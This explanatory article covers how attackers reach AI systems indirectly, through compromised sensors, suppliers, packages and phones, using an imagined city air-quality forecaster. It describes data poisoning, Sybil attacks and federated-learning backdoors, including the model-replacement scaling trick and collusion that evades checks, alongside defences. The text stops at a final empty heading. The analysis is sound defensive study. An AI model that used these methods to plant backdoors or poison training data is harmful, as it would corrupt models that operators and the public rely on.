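# How compromised devices and suppliers give attackers a way into AI systems and their training data

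## What an AI system depends on and how an attacker can use it

An AI system consists of a trained model and everything needed to build and run it. That includes the instruments or people that supply its data, the computers that train and run it, the software on those computers, and the accounts engineers use to manage them. The steps from collecting data through training and testing to running the finished model make up the AI pipeline, and much of this pipeline usually belongs to someone else. In joint guidance with agencies abroad, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, lists the components that a vendor often has to source or manage: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. An attacker could exploit a weakness in any of them.

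An attacker who cannot break into the model itself may start with something the AI system depends on. This path to the system is called an indirect route. It often starts at a connected device, meaning any computer or computer-controlled object on a network, such as a temperature sensor, camera, phone, laptop or server controller. It can also start at a company that sells data or software. Compromising a supplier to reach its customers is a supply chain attack.

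### The dependencies of an air-quality model

An imaginary city forecasts air pollution street by street. Two hundred sensors on lamp posts measure fine particles and nitrogen dioxide and send their readings to storage that the city rents from a cloud company. A commercial supplier adds weather data. Every night, a training program in the cloud reads the stored data and updates the model. The program saves the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training, to a file. Anyone who copies this file has a copy of the model. A server loads the weights, takes in the latest readings and publishes the next day's forecast. The city restricts traffic when the forecast is bad.

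Half a dozen engineers look after all this from their laptops. They write only part of the software and get the rest from software packages, which are reusable code that developers download from a public registry and build into their own programs. A build pipeline automatically tests, assembles and publishes the software, and it holds the credentials it needs to do so. A credential is anything that proves identity to a computer system, such as a password, a key, a session cookie or an access token (which lets one service act in another on a user's behalf without asking for the password again).

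These dependencies form a graph. Each device, supplier, program or account is a node, and an arrow runs from each node to the nodes that depend on it. Each arrow carries data, credentials, code, network access or some combination of these.

| From | To | What the link carries | What an attacker in control of the starting point can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street sensor | Cloud storage | Data | Send false readings into the training data and the live forecast |
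| Weather supplier | Cloud storage | Data | Falsify an input for the whole city at once |
| Sensor maker | Street sensors | Code | Change the built-in software of every sensor |
| Package registry | Build pipeline | Code | Run a program of the attacker's choice inside the build pipeline |
| Build pipeline | Training program and forecast server | Code, credentials | Replace the training program or the running model |
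| Engineer's laptop | Cloud account | Credentials | Read, change or delete whatever the engineer may |
| Office camera | Engineer's laptop | Network access | Attempt to log in to a machine that outsiders cannot reach |

An indirect route is a chain of such links from a node the attacker can reach to the training data, the weights or the running model. The route from a street sensor to the training data has a single link. The route from the office camera is longer, since the attacker goes from the camera to a laptop, then to the cloud account, and then to the stored readings. Using one compromised machine or account to reach others in this way is called lateral movement.

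The four kinds of link give an attacker different amounts of control. Network access only lets the attacker attempt an attack. Data lets the attacker choose what the next machine reads, though not what it runs. Code gives the attacker control of the machine that runs it, along with any credentials the code can find there, and a credential lets the attacker into an account without breaking in. An attacker can also use one kind of link to gain another. For example, a malicious package can enter the build pipeline as code, collect the pipeline's credentials and use them to overwrite the training data. The attacks on LiteLLM, a package that developers use to call language models, entered through this kind of software dependency. A diagram that showed only the flow of data through the air-quality system would leave out the package registry and the camera.

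### Stealing, altering and disabling

An attacker's goal determines which routes into an AI system are useful. To steal the weights or the training data, the attacker needs only read access and a way to get the copy out. An engineer's laptop is ideal for this, while a street sensor that can only upload its own readings is useless.

Altering a system means making it produce what the attacker wants, either by replacing its weights or by tampering with its data. Data poisoning is changing training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants or performs worse. A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the air-quality system, a backdoored model might usually forecast accurately but predict clean air for one district whenever a certain sensor reports an odd sequence of values.

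Disabling means stopping the service or making it worthless. An attacker can do this by deleting the stored data, shutting down the server or poisoning the model so heavily that nobody can use its forecasts.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks in nearly the same way. This taxonomy, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, uses the terms privacy compromise, integrity violation and availability breakdown, and it includes the secrecy of a model's weights under "privacy". For systems that generate text or images, it adds misuse, where an attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the model.

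Poisoning can serve two of these aims. Vassilev and colleagues point out that ordinary accuracy measurements usually reveal poisoning that degrades all of a model's predictions. They describe poisoning that changes only a few chosen predictions, which barely affects those measurements, as "notoriously challenging to defend against". To use a backdoor, the attacker has to influence the training data and later also the live input, to present the trigger. This is difficult in many systems, but much easier in the invented city, where the same sensor supplies both.

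### Two sums that make indirect routes attractive

If each of the three steps on the camera route succeeds half the time, the whole route succeeds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the time. Because the chances multiply, every added step that can fail helps the defender, and a fourth step of the same difficulty would lower the figure to 6.25%. But 12.5% may well be higher than the chance of breaking directly into a carefully guarded cloud store, and an attacker who fails without being noticed can try again. Eight separate attempts at 12.5% each give about a 66% chance of at least one success.

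The larger attraction for an attacker is the number of places to start. If each of the 200 sensors has an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. With only 69 sensors, that chance would still be slightly better than even.

An attacker who needs one particular sensor, and must then get through two further steps with a 50% chance of success at each, succeeds 0.25% of the time. An attacker who can use any sensor succeeds about 22% of the time, provided that every sensor leads onward equally well. Defenders can reduce each sensor's chance of compromise. Cutting it from 1% to 0.1% lowers the chance that at least one sensor is compromised from 87% to about 18%. They can also put the sensors on a separate network, with no credentials that work elsewhere. This stops an attacker from moving on from a compromised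 sensor, but the sensor can still send false readings.

These numbers are illustrative, and both calculations assume independence, meaning that the outcome for one step or device doesn't change the odds for another. Shared passwords break this assumption for chains. If the camera, the laptop and the cloud account all accept the same password, and the attacker learns it by breaking into the camera, the other two steps are certain to succeed. The route then succeeds 50% of the time instead of 12.5%.

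When sensors share firmware, the software built into a device, a single flaw can compromise them all. If all 200 sensors run the same version, and the 1% is entirely the chance that someone finds and uses a flaw in it, then either every sensor is compromised or none is. The chance of losing at least one drops from 87% to 1%, but the expected number of compromised sensors is still two. An attacker who needs only one sensor therefore does better when sensors fail independently. Shared firmware is far better for an attacker who needs to falsify many readings at once, because it raises the chance of compromising 20 or more sensors from below one in a trillion to 1%. A real fleet would lie somewhere between these extremes, so the 87% is best read as an upper figure for devices that share software or passwords.

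Many AI systems rely on the same models and so share the same vulnerabilities, according to the entry on access through a model's programming interface in *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. An attacker can look for a weakness in a model and then attack the applications built on it.

### Where NIST and MITRE place these attacks

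The NIST taxonomy and the MITRE catalogue both cover poisoning and supply chain compromise, but neither describes in much detail how an attacker gains control of an ordinary sensor or laptop.

Vassilev and colleagues place poisoning at the training stage. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data, and in model poisoning, the model and its parameters. Their taxonomy also has a category for supply chain attacks. For predictive systems, such as the air-quality forecaster, it treats these attacks as a form of model poisoning in which a supplier delivers a model or component containing malicious code. For generative systems, it covers them in a separate section on poisoned data and poisoned models. In NIST's 2023 edition, that section also listed a conventional software flaw in the way programs load saved files. The 2025 edition has no such heading. It acknowledges that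 AI inherits the weaknesses of the ordinary software supply chain, but covers only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning.

That choice of scope explains most of what the taxonomy leaves out. Vassilev and colleagues assign attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to "traditional cybersecurity taxonomies". They describe an attacker by capabilities, such as control of training data, source code or the model, and mostly assume the attacker already has them. This is a sensible starting point for studying how models fail, but an attacker who takes the camera route gains such a capability only at the last step.

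Devices come up in a few places. One passage describes attacks on systems that watch industrial plants for intruders. Because operators often retrain these detectors on new plant data, an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during training so that a later attack goes unnoticed. Phones and small networked devices appear as places to run compressed models. An entry named "compromising connected resources" is less relevant than its name suggests. It covers prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions that someone other than its user placed in its input, and the harm spreads from the model to the mailboxes and files it can open.

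MITRE gets closer to the devices. The July 2026 edition of ATLAS sorts attacks into 16 tactics, the attacker's immediate goals, and lists techniques for reaching them. "AI Supply Chain Compromise" is one technique with six kinds:

- hardware, such as the processors on which models run
- AI software
- data, including the labels that outside contractors attach to it
- models that a developer downloads and adapts
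- container registries, which store ready-to-run bundles of software
- tools that let an AI agent act in other programs

"Training Data Poisoning" is a separate technique. According to its entry, attackers can poison the data through direct access to a training pipeline or by passing an already poisoned dataset through the supply chain.

Each technique has a grade for the evidence behind it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define "Feasible" as shown to work in a research or academic setting, and "Demonstrated" and "Realized" rank above it. Hardware compromise is graded Feasible and container registry compromise Demonstrated, while the other four kinds of supply chain compromise and training data poisoning are graded Realized. The training data entry also covers datasets that contain ordinary malware, which can harm the computer that opens them without affecting what a model learns, so the grades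 need to be read with some care.

A high grade for poisoning also does not mean that attackers have done it through devices. The three real cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe involve hostile chat messages to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, in 2016; millions of emails meant to mislead Gmail's spam filter; and altered malware samples submitted to VirusTotal, a threat intelligence service. In each case the system kept learning from material that outsiders could send it, and Vassilev and colleagues mention no compromised device. The air-quality model also keeps learning, but an outsider would have to gain control of a sensor, a supplier or an account before sending it data.

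ATLAS covers parts of that route. Its description of initial access includes mobile devices and sensor platforms among the possible targets. "Physical Environment Access" covers tampering at the place where a system collects its data, and "Valid Accounts" covers credentials that let an attacker change the files used to build a model. In October 2025 MITRE added lateral movement as a tactic, with training pipelines and model registries among the possible targets. The supply chain entry, however, covers only "the unique portions of the AI supply chain", and engineers' laptops and office cameras are not unique to AI.

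MITRE covers those in ATT&CK, an older and more general catalogue to which many ATLAS entries refer. Version 20, dated October 2026 in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), covers company networks, mobile devices and industrial control systems. Describing the whole camera route therefore takes ATT&CK for the camera and the laptop, ATLAS for the stolen account and the move to the training pipeline, and the NIST taxonomy for the effect of the altered readings on the model. A city that checked its forecaster against the NIST taxonomy alone would examine only the last of these steps and could easily miss the camera.

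## Compromised sensors that feed false readings into training data

The shortest indirect route into the air-quality model is through a street sensor, because its readings go into the training data. Suppose a factory owner doesn't want the model to learn that pollution rises downwind of his chimney. He could take control of the sensor outside his gate, for instance through a firmware flaw, and make it report lower numbers. He could also leave the device alone and blow filtered air at its inlet. The sensor would then correctly measure the filtered air, but its readings would be wrong for the street.

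### From the lamp post to the retrained model

The false reading travels from the device to a gateway and then into storage, where it gets a label and stays until the model is next retrained. The city could catch it at any of these points, using different tools at each.

Inspecting the sensor can reveal a blocked inlet or a broken seal, and comparing its firmware with the maker's official version can expose altered code. The city can also place a calibrated instrument beside the sensor for a few days and compare their readings. However, an attacker who notices the second instrument can make the sensor send accurate readings until the instrument is removed.

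The gateway is a small computer that collects readings from nearby sensors and forwards them. It can reject impossible values, wrong timestamps and messages from unknown devices. It can also compare neighbours, since one sensor that reports clean air among four that report smog is probably faulty, hijacked or in an unusual spot. Gateways often have little computing power, however. Abrishami, Dadkhah and colleagues, in *Classification and Analysis of Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks in IoT*, point out that a gateway may have to choose which signals it authenticates. (IoT, the Internet of Things, is a common name for connected devices.)

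If the gateway stores every reading with the device, the time and the firmware version, the city has provenance, a checkable record of where the data came from and what happened to it. The city can then delete everything the hijacked sensor sent. Nobody can later separate out that sensor's contribution if the gateway stores only an average for the district.

A label is the right answer attached to a training example. In many systems people supply the labels, as when a security analyst marks network traffic as an attack or as harmless, and a second analyst can check the first. The forecaster's label for Monday's data is instead the pollution that the sensors measured on Tuesday, so the hijacked sensor supplies both the input and the label for its street. A few reference stations behind locked doors would give the city labels that the factory owner can't alter.

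The city's last chance to catch the effects of false readings comes at retraining, when it can compare the new model with the previous day's model on trustworthy test data and keep the old one if the new one is worse. Like other accuracy measurements, this comparison will probably miss a model that makes errors on only one street and only when the wind is from the west.

### Why retraining on fresh data increases the exposure

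Nightly retraining gives the attacker a new chance every day to change what the model learns. If the city had trained the model only once, on data gathered before the attack, false readings could distort its forecasts but not change what it had learned. Because the city publishes its forecasts, the attacker can also see how much the last batch of false readings changed the model and adjust the next one. The 200 sensors each report once a minute, producing 288,000 readings a day, more than anyone has time to check between retrainings.

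Some systems update after every reading, which is called online learning, so there is no finished batch of data to inspect. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) note in *Online AutoML* that each false reading then distorts the model immediately, and that an attacker can introduce false readings gradually enough to escape timely notice. Because traffic, weather and habits change and the model has to adapt, such systems often include a drift detector, which raises an alarm when the pattern of the model's errors changes. A patient attacker can make false readings resemble an ordinary change of this kind.

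Retraining does give the defender one advantage. If the forecaster trains only on the last 90 days of readings, the false ones drop out of its training data 90 days after the attack stops, whereas a model trained only once stays affected until someone replaces it.

### An alarm that adjusts to false readings

The effect is easiest to see in an alarm with a single threshold. Suppose a station's clean readings follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2. The operator sets the alarm three standard deviations above the mean, at 50 + 3 × 2 = 56, so about one clean reading in 740 exceeds it. The system recalculates the threshold every month from recent data, and an attacker falsifies 5% of that data, setting every false reading to 70.

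The mean rises only to 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 70 = 51, but the variance (the square of the standard deviation) rises much more. The spread of the clean readings contributes 0.95 × 2² = 3.8, and the gap between the clean and false readings contributes 0.95 × 0.05 × 20² = 19. The total is 22.8, so the standard deviation is about 4.77 and the new threshold is 51 + 3 × 4.77, or about 65.3. A real pollution episode at 60 or 65 no longer sets off the alarm.

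The false readings at 70 still trigger the alarm, and an attentive operator would investigate. But if 10% of the data is false, the threshold rises to 70.9 and the false readings no longer trigger the alarm either.

The usual remedy is to replace the mean with the median, the middle value, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the readings from their own median. For bell-curve data, 1.4826 × MAD equals the standard deviation, so the threshold becomes

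median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD.

With 5% of the readings at 70, the median moves from 50 to 50.13 and the median absolute deviation from 1.35 to 1.44. The threshold rises from 56 to about 56.5.

| False readings in the data | Mean plus three standard deviations | Median and MAD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0 | 56.0 |
| 5% at 70 | 65.3 | 56.5 |
| 10% at 70 | 70.9 | 57.1 |
| 20% at 70 | 78.6 | 58.9 |
| 40% at 70 | 87.8 | 69.2 |
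| 5% at 55 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| 20% at 55 | 59.0 | 58.9 |

A median-based threshold protects against false readings that are extreme and few. It has almost no advantage over a mean-based one when the false readings are close to normal, at 55, because they hardly move either threshold. Readings at 55 never set off the alarm, so a filter that discards everything above the threshold would let them all into the training data.

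That is enough for the factory owner, who wants the sensor to report 48 instead of the true value of 54 when the wind blows from his chimney, and has no interest in moving an alarm. Both numbers are ordinary, and 48 is wrong only for that wind, so no statistic calculated from the readings alone can reveal the error.

A slow drift also gets past the median. Robust statistics rely on most of the data being accurate, and the factory owner cannot corrupt half of the city's 200 sensors. But if the city sets each sensor's threshold from that sensor's own last 30 days, he controls all the data behind the threshold for a sensor he has compromised. He raises its readings by another 0.1 each day. After 200 days the sensor reports 70 on average and its threshold, even with the median and the MAD, has risen to about 75. The alarm goes off slightly more often, for roughly one reading in 160, but no day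 looks much different from the day before. Uncompromised sensors also drift as they age and collect dust, which gives the operator an innocent explanation. To catch this, the city would have to compare the sensor with something outside the attacker's control, such as its neighbours or its level at the last calibration.

### Experiments that start from a finished dataset

Researchers have tested poisoning of device data mainly on intrusion detectors, models that sort the network traffic of connected devices into attacks and harmless activity. In three of these studies, they altered part of a finished dataset and trained models on the result, without breaking into any device. They therefore assumed that the attacker already had access to the training data, and measured only what happened after that.

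Abrishami and colleagues flipped labels in the training data, so that attacks were labeled harmless and harmless traffic was labeled as attacks. They trained a support vector machine, a model that draws a boundary between two classes. With 5% of the labels flipped, its accuracy fell from 98–99% to 95–97%. Accuracy was 76–82% with 20% flipped and 46–53% with 50% flipped. Accuracy near 50% is unsurprising when half the labels are wrong, so the figures for smaller shares are more useful. The results were similar whether the researchers flipped the samples nearest the boundary or those farthest from it.

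Even at 50%, at least 95% of the traffic that the detector reported as an attack really was one, but it now missed about half of the attacks. False alarms stayed rare partly because the dataset contains very little harmless traffic. Still, an operator who judged the detector by its false alarms would have seen nothing wrong. Flipping the labels of one attack type mainly made the detector miss that type, so an attacker could make it miss the kind of attack he was planning.

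Abrishami and colleagues also tried repairing labels by comparing each sample with its ten nearest neighbours and changing its label if most of them disagreed. This method can change a correct label to a wrong one where most of the neighbours are poisoned. With 30% of the labels flipped at random, it changed about 410 correct labels to wrong ones on average and left about 130 flipped labels in place.

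Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, tested more broadly, using four kinds of model, three datasets and four ways of poisoning them. Label flipping did the most harm, cutting accuracy by up to 40%. Logistic regression and a neural network lost more accuracy than random forests and gradient boosting, which both combine many decision trees. Making malicious traffic resemble harmless traffic badly damaged the first two models on one dataset but had little effect on the other two datasets. The paper gives no poisoning rate for these results, so the 40% could come from a small, realistic amount of poison or a huge one, and it can't be compared with the figures from Abrishami and colleagues.

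Nwokoye and colleagues fed device traffic to five online learners. With 40% of the labels changed, two of them fell from 90% and 94% accuracy to 19% and 29%, and a third fell from 94% to 84%. The other two stayed at 94.2%, but they probably weren't robust, because a program that always gave the most common answer would match their accuracy, precision and recall almost exactly. They may have learned nothing that the changed labels could disrupt.

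The same study tested adversarial training, in which the defender adds poisoned examples so that the model learns to handle them. With every label flipped, this raised one learner's accuracy from about 6% to 91%. On clean data, though, the same learner scored 11% with the defence and 94% without it. Results this erratic need repeated runs, which Nwokoye and colleagues leave for future work.

An operator could not have used the study's drift alarms to tell an attack from ordinary change. When the researchers flipped labels, no alarm coincided with an altered sample. When they added random noise to the measurements instead, the detector that raised the most alarms went off 24 times in one run and hit an altered sample once. Since 40% of the samples in that run carried noise, alarms at random moments should have hit about ten, so the count may reflect how the study matched alarms to samples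 more than any property of the detector. Some detectors also went off 13 times on unaltered data.

### Detecting poison by its source

All these defences examine the data without considering its source. *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, IBM, 2018) proposes using the source to detect poisoned data. Its example closely resembles the invented city. A regulator places sensors around factories to learn how emissions affect the air, and a factory manager releases a harmful chemical beside the sensors when he expects the air to be very good. The model then fails to connect the chemical with pollution. But the manager can reach only the sensors at his own factory, so the poisoned data is concentrated in a few sources.

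The method works as follows:

1. Group the readings by some feature of their origin, such as the sensor, the factory or the firmware version.
2. Train one model on all the data and another on all the data except one group.
3. Test both models on data that the regulator trusts.
4. Discard the group if the model does better without it by more than a set margin, and repeat for the other groups.

An older method tested data points one at a time. Removing a hundred false readings together changes a model more visibly than removing one, and testing in groups takes far fewer rounds of training.

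Baracaldo and colleagues set the margin at the mean plus one standard deviation of 20 measurements of how much an honest group changes the result. If these changes follow a bell curve, about 16% of honest groups will exceed the margin by chance. That would mean discarding one or two of ten honest devices, or about 32 honest sensors every night from the city's 200. The user can widen the margin, but this lets more poisoned data through.

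The researchers generated good and poisoned data points and divided them among simulated devices rather than using real sensors. In the first experiment, ten uncompromised devices supplied 1,000 good points and two compromised ones supplied 200 poisoned points. The method needed at least 100 trusted points to do better than no defence, and with 380 it came close to a perfect filter. With 300 trusted points and ten devices, it still improved the model when seven of the devices were compromised. In a second experiment, on images of handwritten digits, 90 trusted points were enough for a large improvement.

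They also built a version for users who have no trusted data. It sets aside part of each group's data for testing, but doesn't use a group's own test data to judge that group. This version helped while less than 25% of the data was poisoned. At 25% it did no better than no defence, although the paper's discussion of related work claims that it still helps at that level. Trusted data explains most of the difference between 25% and 70%, because it gives the regulator an outside standard. Without that standard, the method can only check the devices' data against data from other devices, so it depends on an honest majority, much as the median does.

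Devices that work together can evade a check that removes each device's data and measures the change in accuracy. In a small simulation, Baracaldo and colleagues had device A supply false points that moved the model's boundary from 0 to 4.54, while device B supplied false points between the old boundary and the new one. When they removed A's data to test it, the boundary moved back towards its correct position and B's false points began to count as errors. Measured accuracy fell from 89% to 78%, so A's data appeared useful. They propose rechecking every cleared device whenever the method catches another one. The method can detect B, and once B's data is removed, it can detect A too. In the worst case, the number of tests grows with the square of the number of devices, so 200 sensors would require 40,000 tests.

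The trusted data must also cover the situation the attacker targets. If the city's reference stations are all in the east, they won't reveal the model's errors about a factory in the west, and the poisoned group will pass the test.

### What a signed reading proves

Grouping readings by source works only if the stated source is the real one. If the factory owner could send readings in the names of other sensors, he could spread the poisoned readings thinly across all the groups. Baracaldo and colleagues assume that nobody can forge a reading's origin, and digital signatures are the usual way to ensure this. Each sensor uses a secret key to calculate a signature from every reading, and the gateway checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if someone alters the reading on the way. A time and serial number inside the signed message stop an attacker from resending old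 readings. For stronger protection, Baracaldo and colleagues suggest a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose tiny manufacturing differences give each chip an identity that no other chip can reproduce.

A valid signature proves which device sent a reading and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the reading is true. An attacker who controls the sensor's firmware can make it sign invented numbers with its own valid key, without copying the key. Someone can also falsify readings without touching the software, by blowing filtered air at the inlet. The signature is still useful afterwards because it identifies the sensor that sent each false reading, so the city can remove them all together.

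Leaving out one sensor's data at a time is less useful against a malicious firmware update that compromises all 200 sensors, because removing one poisoned sensor's data would change almost nothing. Grouping the data by firmware version might reveal the attack if some sensors still ran the old version. If all of them had installed the update, the city would have only data from other instruments to rely on. The grouping has to match the way an attack spreads, which the city doesn't know in advance, so it would do well to try several groupings.

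### One machine that poses as a thousand vehicles

A city that runs its own sensors can register a key for each one. A service that accepts data from anybody's phone has no list of known devices, so an attacker can invent fake devices instead of hijacking real ones. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, in which one participant pretends to be many.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Ghost Riders*, carried out such an attack on Waze, a navigation service that estimates traffic from the positions and speeds of its users' phones. They worked out how the app communicates with Waze and wrote a small program that imitated a phone. A single server ran 1,000 of these simulated vehicles with 11% of its memory and 2% of its processing power. The researchers simulated vehicles moving at 15 miles per hour on a secluded Texas highway in the middle of the night, with no real users within miles.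 Waze showed a traffic jam after five minutes and kept it on the map for the rest of the hour-long test.

An empty road is an easy target, and one slow imaginary vehicle was enough to create a jam there. On a busy road the false vehicles have to outweigh real ones. From further experiments, Wang and colleagues inferred that Waze calculated the speed of traffic roughly as

(speed of the larger group × its size + average speed of all vehicles × size of the smaller group) ÷ number of vehicles.

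Suppose 30 real cars travel at 65 miles per hour and 10 false ones report 10. The plain average is about 51, but this formula gives about 62, so it limits the damage. With 30 false cars and 10 real ones, the plain average is about 24 and the formula gives about 13. A rule that favours the majority protects the map only while real cars outnumber false ones, and an attacker can add imaginary vehicles with very little effort.

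Wang and colleagues considered the obvious checks, including email addresses, text messages to a phone number, puzzles that only humans should solve, and the phone's serial number. They concluded that an attacker can fake each of these or buy it in bulk. When Waze introduced text-message verification, the researchers bypassed it and told the company.

Their own proposal relies on phones physically meeting. When two phones are close together, the server has one broadcast a random code over WiFi and the other report what it received. A false vehicle has no radio, so it can't take part. In tests between cars driving at about 65 miles per hour, the second phone picked up the code 98% of the time within 80 metres and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres. As phones meet over weeks and months, the honest ones form a dense network. The false vehicles connect to that network only through the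 few real phones the attacker carries around, so software can pick them out as a separate cluster.

In a simulation with 10,000 honest users and 1,000 false vehicles, an attacker with one real phone could hide almost none of the false vehicles. The attacker needed at least 500 real phones to reduce detection to guesswork. This result depends on simulated encounters, because Wang and colleagues had no suitable record of real ones. The idea also suits phones better than sensors on lamp posts, which never meet. If the city invited residents to connect their own air sensors, it would face the same problem as Waze and would need another way to verify that each sensor exists and is at its reported location.

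### Evidence from working systems

Of these studies, only the Waze experiment put false data into a live commercial service. It changed a current traffic estimate, but Wang and colleagues did not examine whether the false jam affected any model later trained on the stored data. The jam did not appear on Google Maps, which takes some information from Waze, though false accident reports did.

Other people have faked device data for their own benefit. Wang and colleagues mention "ghost drivers" on Uber, who generated fake rides to earn bonuses, and Pokémon Go players who falsified their location to cheat. Neither group was trying to poison a model. According to Sophos' *How to prevent snoops from stalking you in Waze with ghost drivers* (2016), Waze stated that no similar attacks had taken place in real conditions without the participants' knowledge. The company's assurance mainly concerned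 the use of imaginary vehicles to follow real users.

None of these studies documents hijacked sensors poisoning a model in everyday use, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. In *PhD school*, a doctoral research plan on poisoned sensor data, Petrovic notes that operators of safety-critical systems such as water networks rarely release their data, so researchers often have to work with artificial datasets. An operator might also miss an attack in its own records, because a hijacked sensor's readings can look exactly like those of a broken one.

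## Compromised devices that help train a shared model

The air-quality sensors send their readings to a central store, where the city can inspect them. People are less willing to hand over everything they type on a phone. Federated learning lets them keep that data on their own devices. Many devices each use their own data to compute changes to a shared model, and send only those changes to a server. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists Google's keyboard app Gboard, Apple's voice assistant Siri and credit ratings at the Chinese bank WeBank as real uses.

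For a keyboard that predicts the next word, one round of training works like this:

1. The server picks some devices at random, say 100 out of several million, and sends them the current weights.
2. Each device trains the model on its own data, such as recently typed sentences, and ends up with slightly different weights.
3. Each device sends back the difference between its new weights and the ones it received.
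4. The server averages the differences and adds the average to the shared model.

In symbols, the rule is

w(t+1) = w(t) + (1/m) Σ Δᵢ,

where w(t) stands for the weights at the start of the round, m for the number of devices in the round and Δᵢ for the change from device i. Engineers call this federated averaging. The server then picks other devices and starts again, often for thousands of rounds.

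A hijacked phone gives an attacker more influence here than a hijacked sensor does, because the phone does the training. An attacker who controls the training software can send the server any numbers, which is called model poisoning, while one who can only tamper with the phone's data is limited to changes to the model that ordinary training would produce from some set of data. The server can't check a change against the data behind it because it never sees that data.

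### How far one device can move the model

Suppose 100 devices take part in a round and training is nearly finished. The honest devices' changes to a given weight roughly cancel out. An attacker who wants to raise that weight by 1 must send a change of 100, because the server will divide it by 100.

The attacker can do the same to every weight at once. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) calls this model replacement. The attacker trains a private copy of the model, X, which does its normal job well but also contains a backdoor. The attacker then sends m × (X − w(t)). After the server divides by m and adds the result to w(t), the new shared model is almost exactly X. Without the multiplication, averaging dilutes the backdoor and later rounds soon erase what remains of it.

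The simplest defence is to limit the size of each change. If the server reduces every change larger than 1 to 1, the attacker in the example moves the weight by only 0.01. The limit usually applies to the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared parts. An attacker who spreads a change of length 1 evenly over 10,000 weights can alter each by 0.01, and averaging reduces that to 0.0001.

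The server also has to pick the attacker's device. If 0.1% of all devices are compromised, a round of 100 devices includes at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. If 0.01% are compromised, the probability is about 1%.

Over 1,000 rounds, an attacker with 0.1% of the devices gets about 100 turns. If each turn moves the weight by 0.01, the attacker could still move it by 1 in total, provided that updates from honest devices never move it back. Those updates will move it back if the weight matters for the honest devices' own data, but they are unlikely to do so for a backdoor that responds only to a sentence nobody else types.

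### Eight participants in 80,000

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on two tasks. In the first, 100 simulated participants trained an image classifier, and the attacker wanted it to label certain cars, such as green ones or ones with racing stripes, as birds. In the second, about 83,000 Reddit users, each representing one phone, trained a model to predict the next word. The attacker wanted it to end certain sentences with a chosen word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is".

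One compromised participant, picked in a single round, was enough to plant a backdoor in the shared model. Accuracy on the backdoor immediately rose to almost 100% and then declined, while accuracy on the normal task hardly changed. Some word backdoors lasted for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors with rare trigger sentences lasted longer than those with common ones, because a phone updates a word's weights only if its owner has used that word.

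An attacker who controls several participants has them picked for training more often and can renew the backdoor. With 8 participants out of 80,000, the model predicted the attacker's word half the time on average, even though it got only about 20% of ordinary words right. The paper gives two figures for how many participants an attacker would need to match this only by poisoning training data: 400 in the introduction, which is 50 times as many, and 2.5%, or about 2,000, in the results.

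The attack was much harder when the server limited the size of changes and added random noise to the average. In rounds of 1,000 participants, the attacker then needed to control about 50 of them at once. Five of the ten trigger sentences needed changes too large for the limit. Bagdasaryan and colleagues stress that settings strict enough to stop the attack also made the model worse at its normal task. But an attacker with 0.01% of all devices would on average have one device in every ten such rounds, and almost never 50 in the same round. The test measured the backdoor after a single round, so it doesn't rule out a slower attack that stays under the limit.

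### Averages that ignore outliers

A server can also replace the plain average with one that extreme values can't distort. Suppose nine honest devices send changes of −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 for one weight, and an attacker sends 100. The plain average is 10. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values, here 100 and −0.3, and averages the other eight, which gives about 0.04. The attacker would have had the same effect by sending 0.2. The server repeats this for every weight, and it has to choose how many values to drop by guessing how many devices are compromised.

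Krum, another robust rule, compares whole changes instead of single weights. It adds up the distances from each device's change to its nearest neighbours, and uses only the change with the smallest total. Multi-Krum selects several changes this way and averages them.

These rules treat updates that differ from most others as suspicious, but honest users' updates sometimes differ too. Suppose 3 of 100 phones belong to speakers of a dialect, and only their phones raise a certain weight, each by 1. The plain average raises it by 0.03. A trimmed mean that drops the three highest and three lowest values leaves it unchanged, so the keyboard never learns the dialect word. In the Reddit experiment, replacing the average with the median cut accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even without an attack.

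The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the rule, though. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared several rules on an image task with 1,000 devices whose data differed. Plain averaging, a size limit and a trimmed mean all reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2% and the median 84.2%. Krum reached only 46.9%, which is not very surprising because it discards every change but one in each round. The other rules' good overall scores could still hide lower accuracy for a few unusual users.

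Krum is also slow, because the server must compare the changes from every pair of devices. A round of 100 devices has 4,950 pairs, while a round of 5,000, which Shejwalkar and colleagues consider possible in practice, has about 12.5 million. Krum can also help the attacker, because honest changes vary widely and a backdoored model placed close to the current one may well have the nearest neighbours. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that controlling a tiny fraction of 1,000 participants was enough to make Krum choose the attacker's model with high probability, without the attacker having to enlarge its changes.

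### When the server cannot see individual changes

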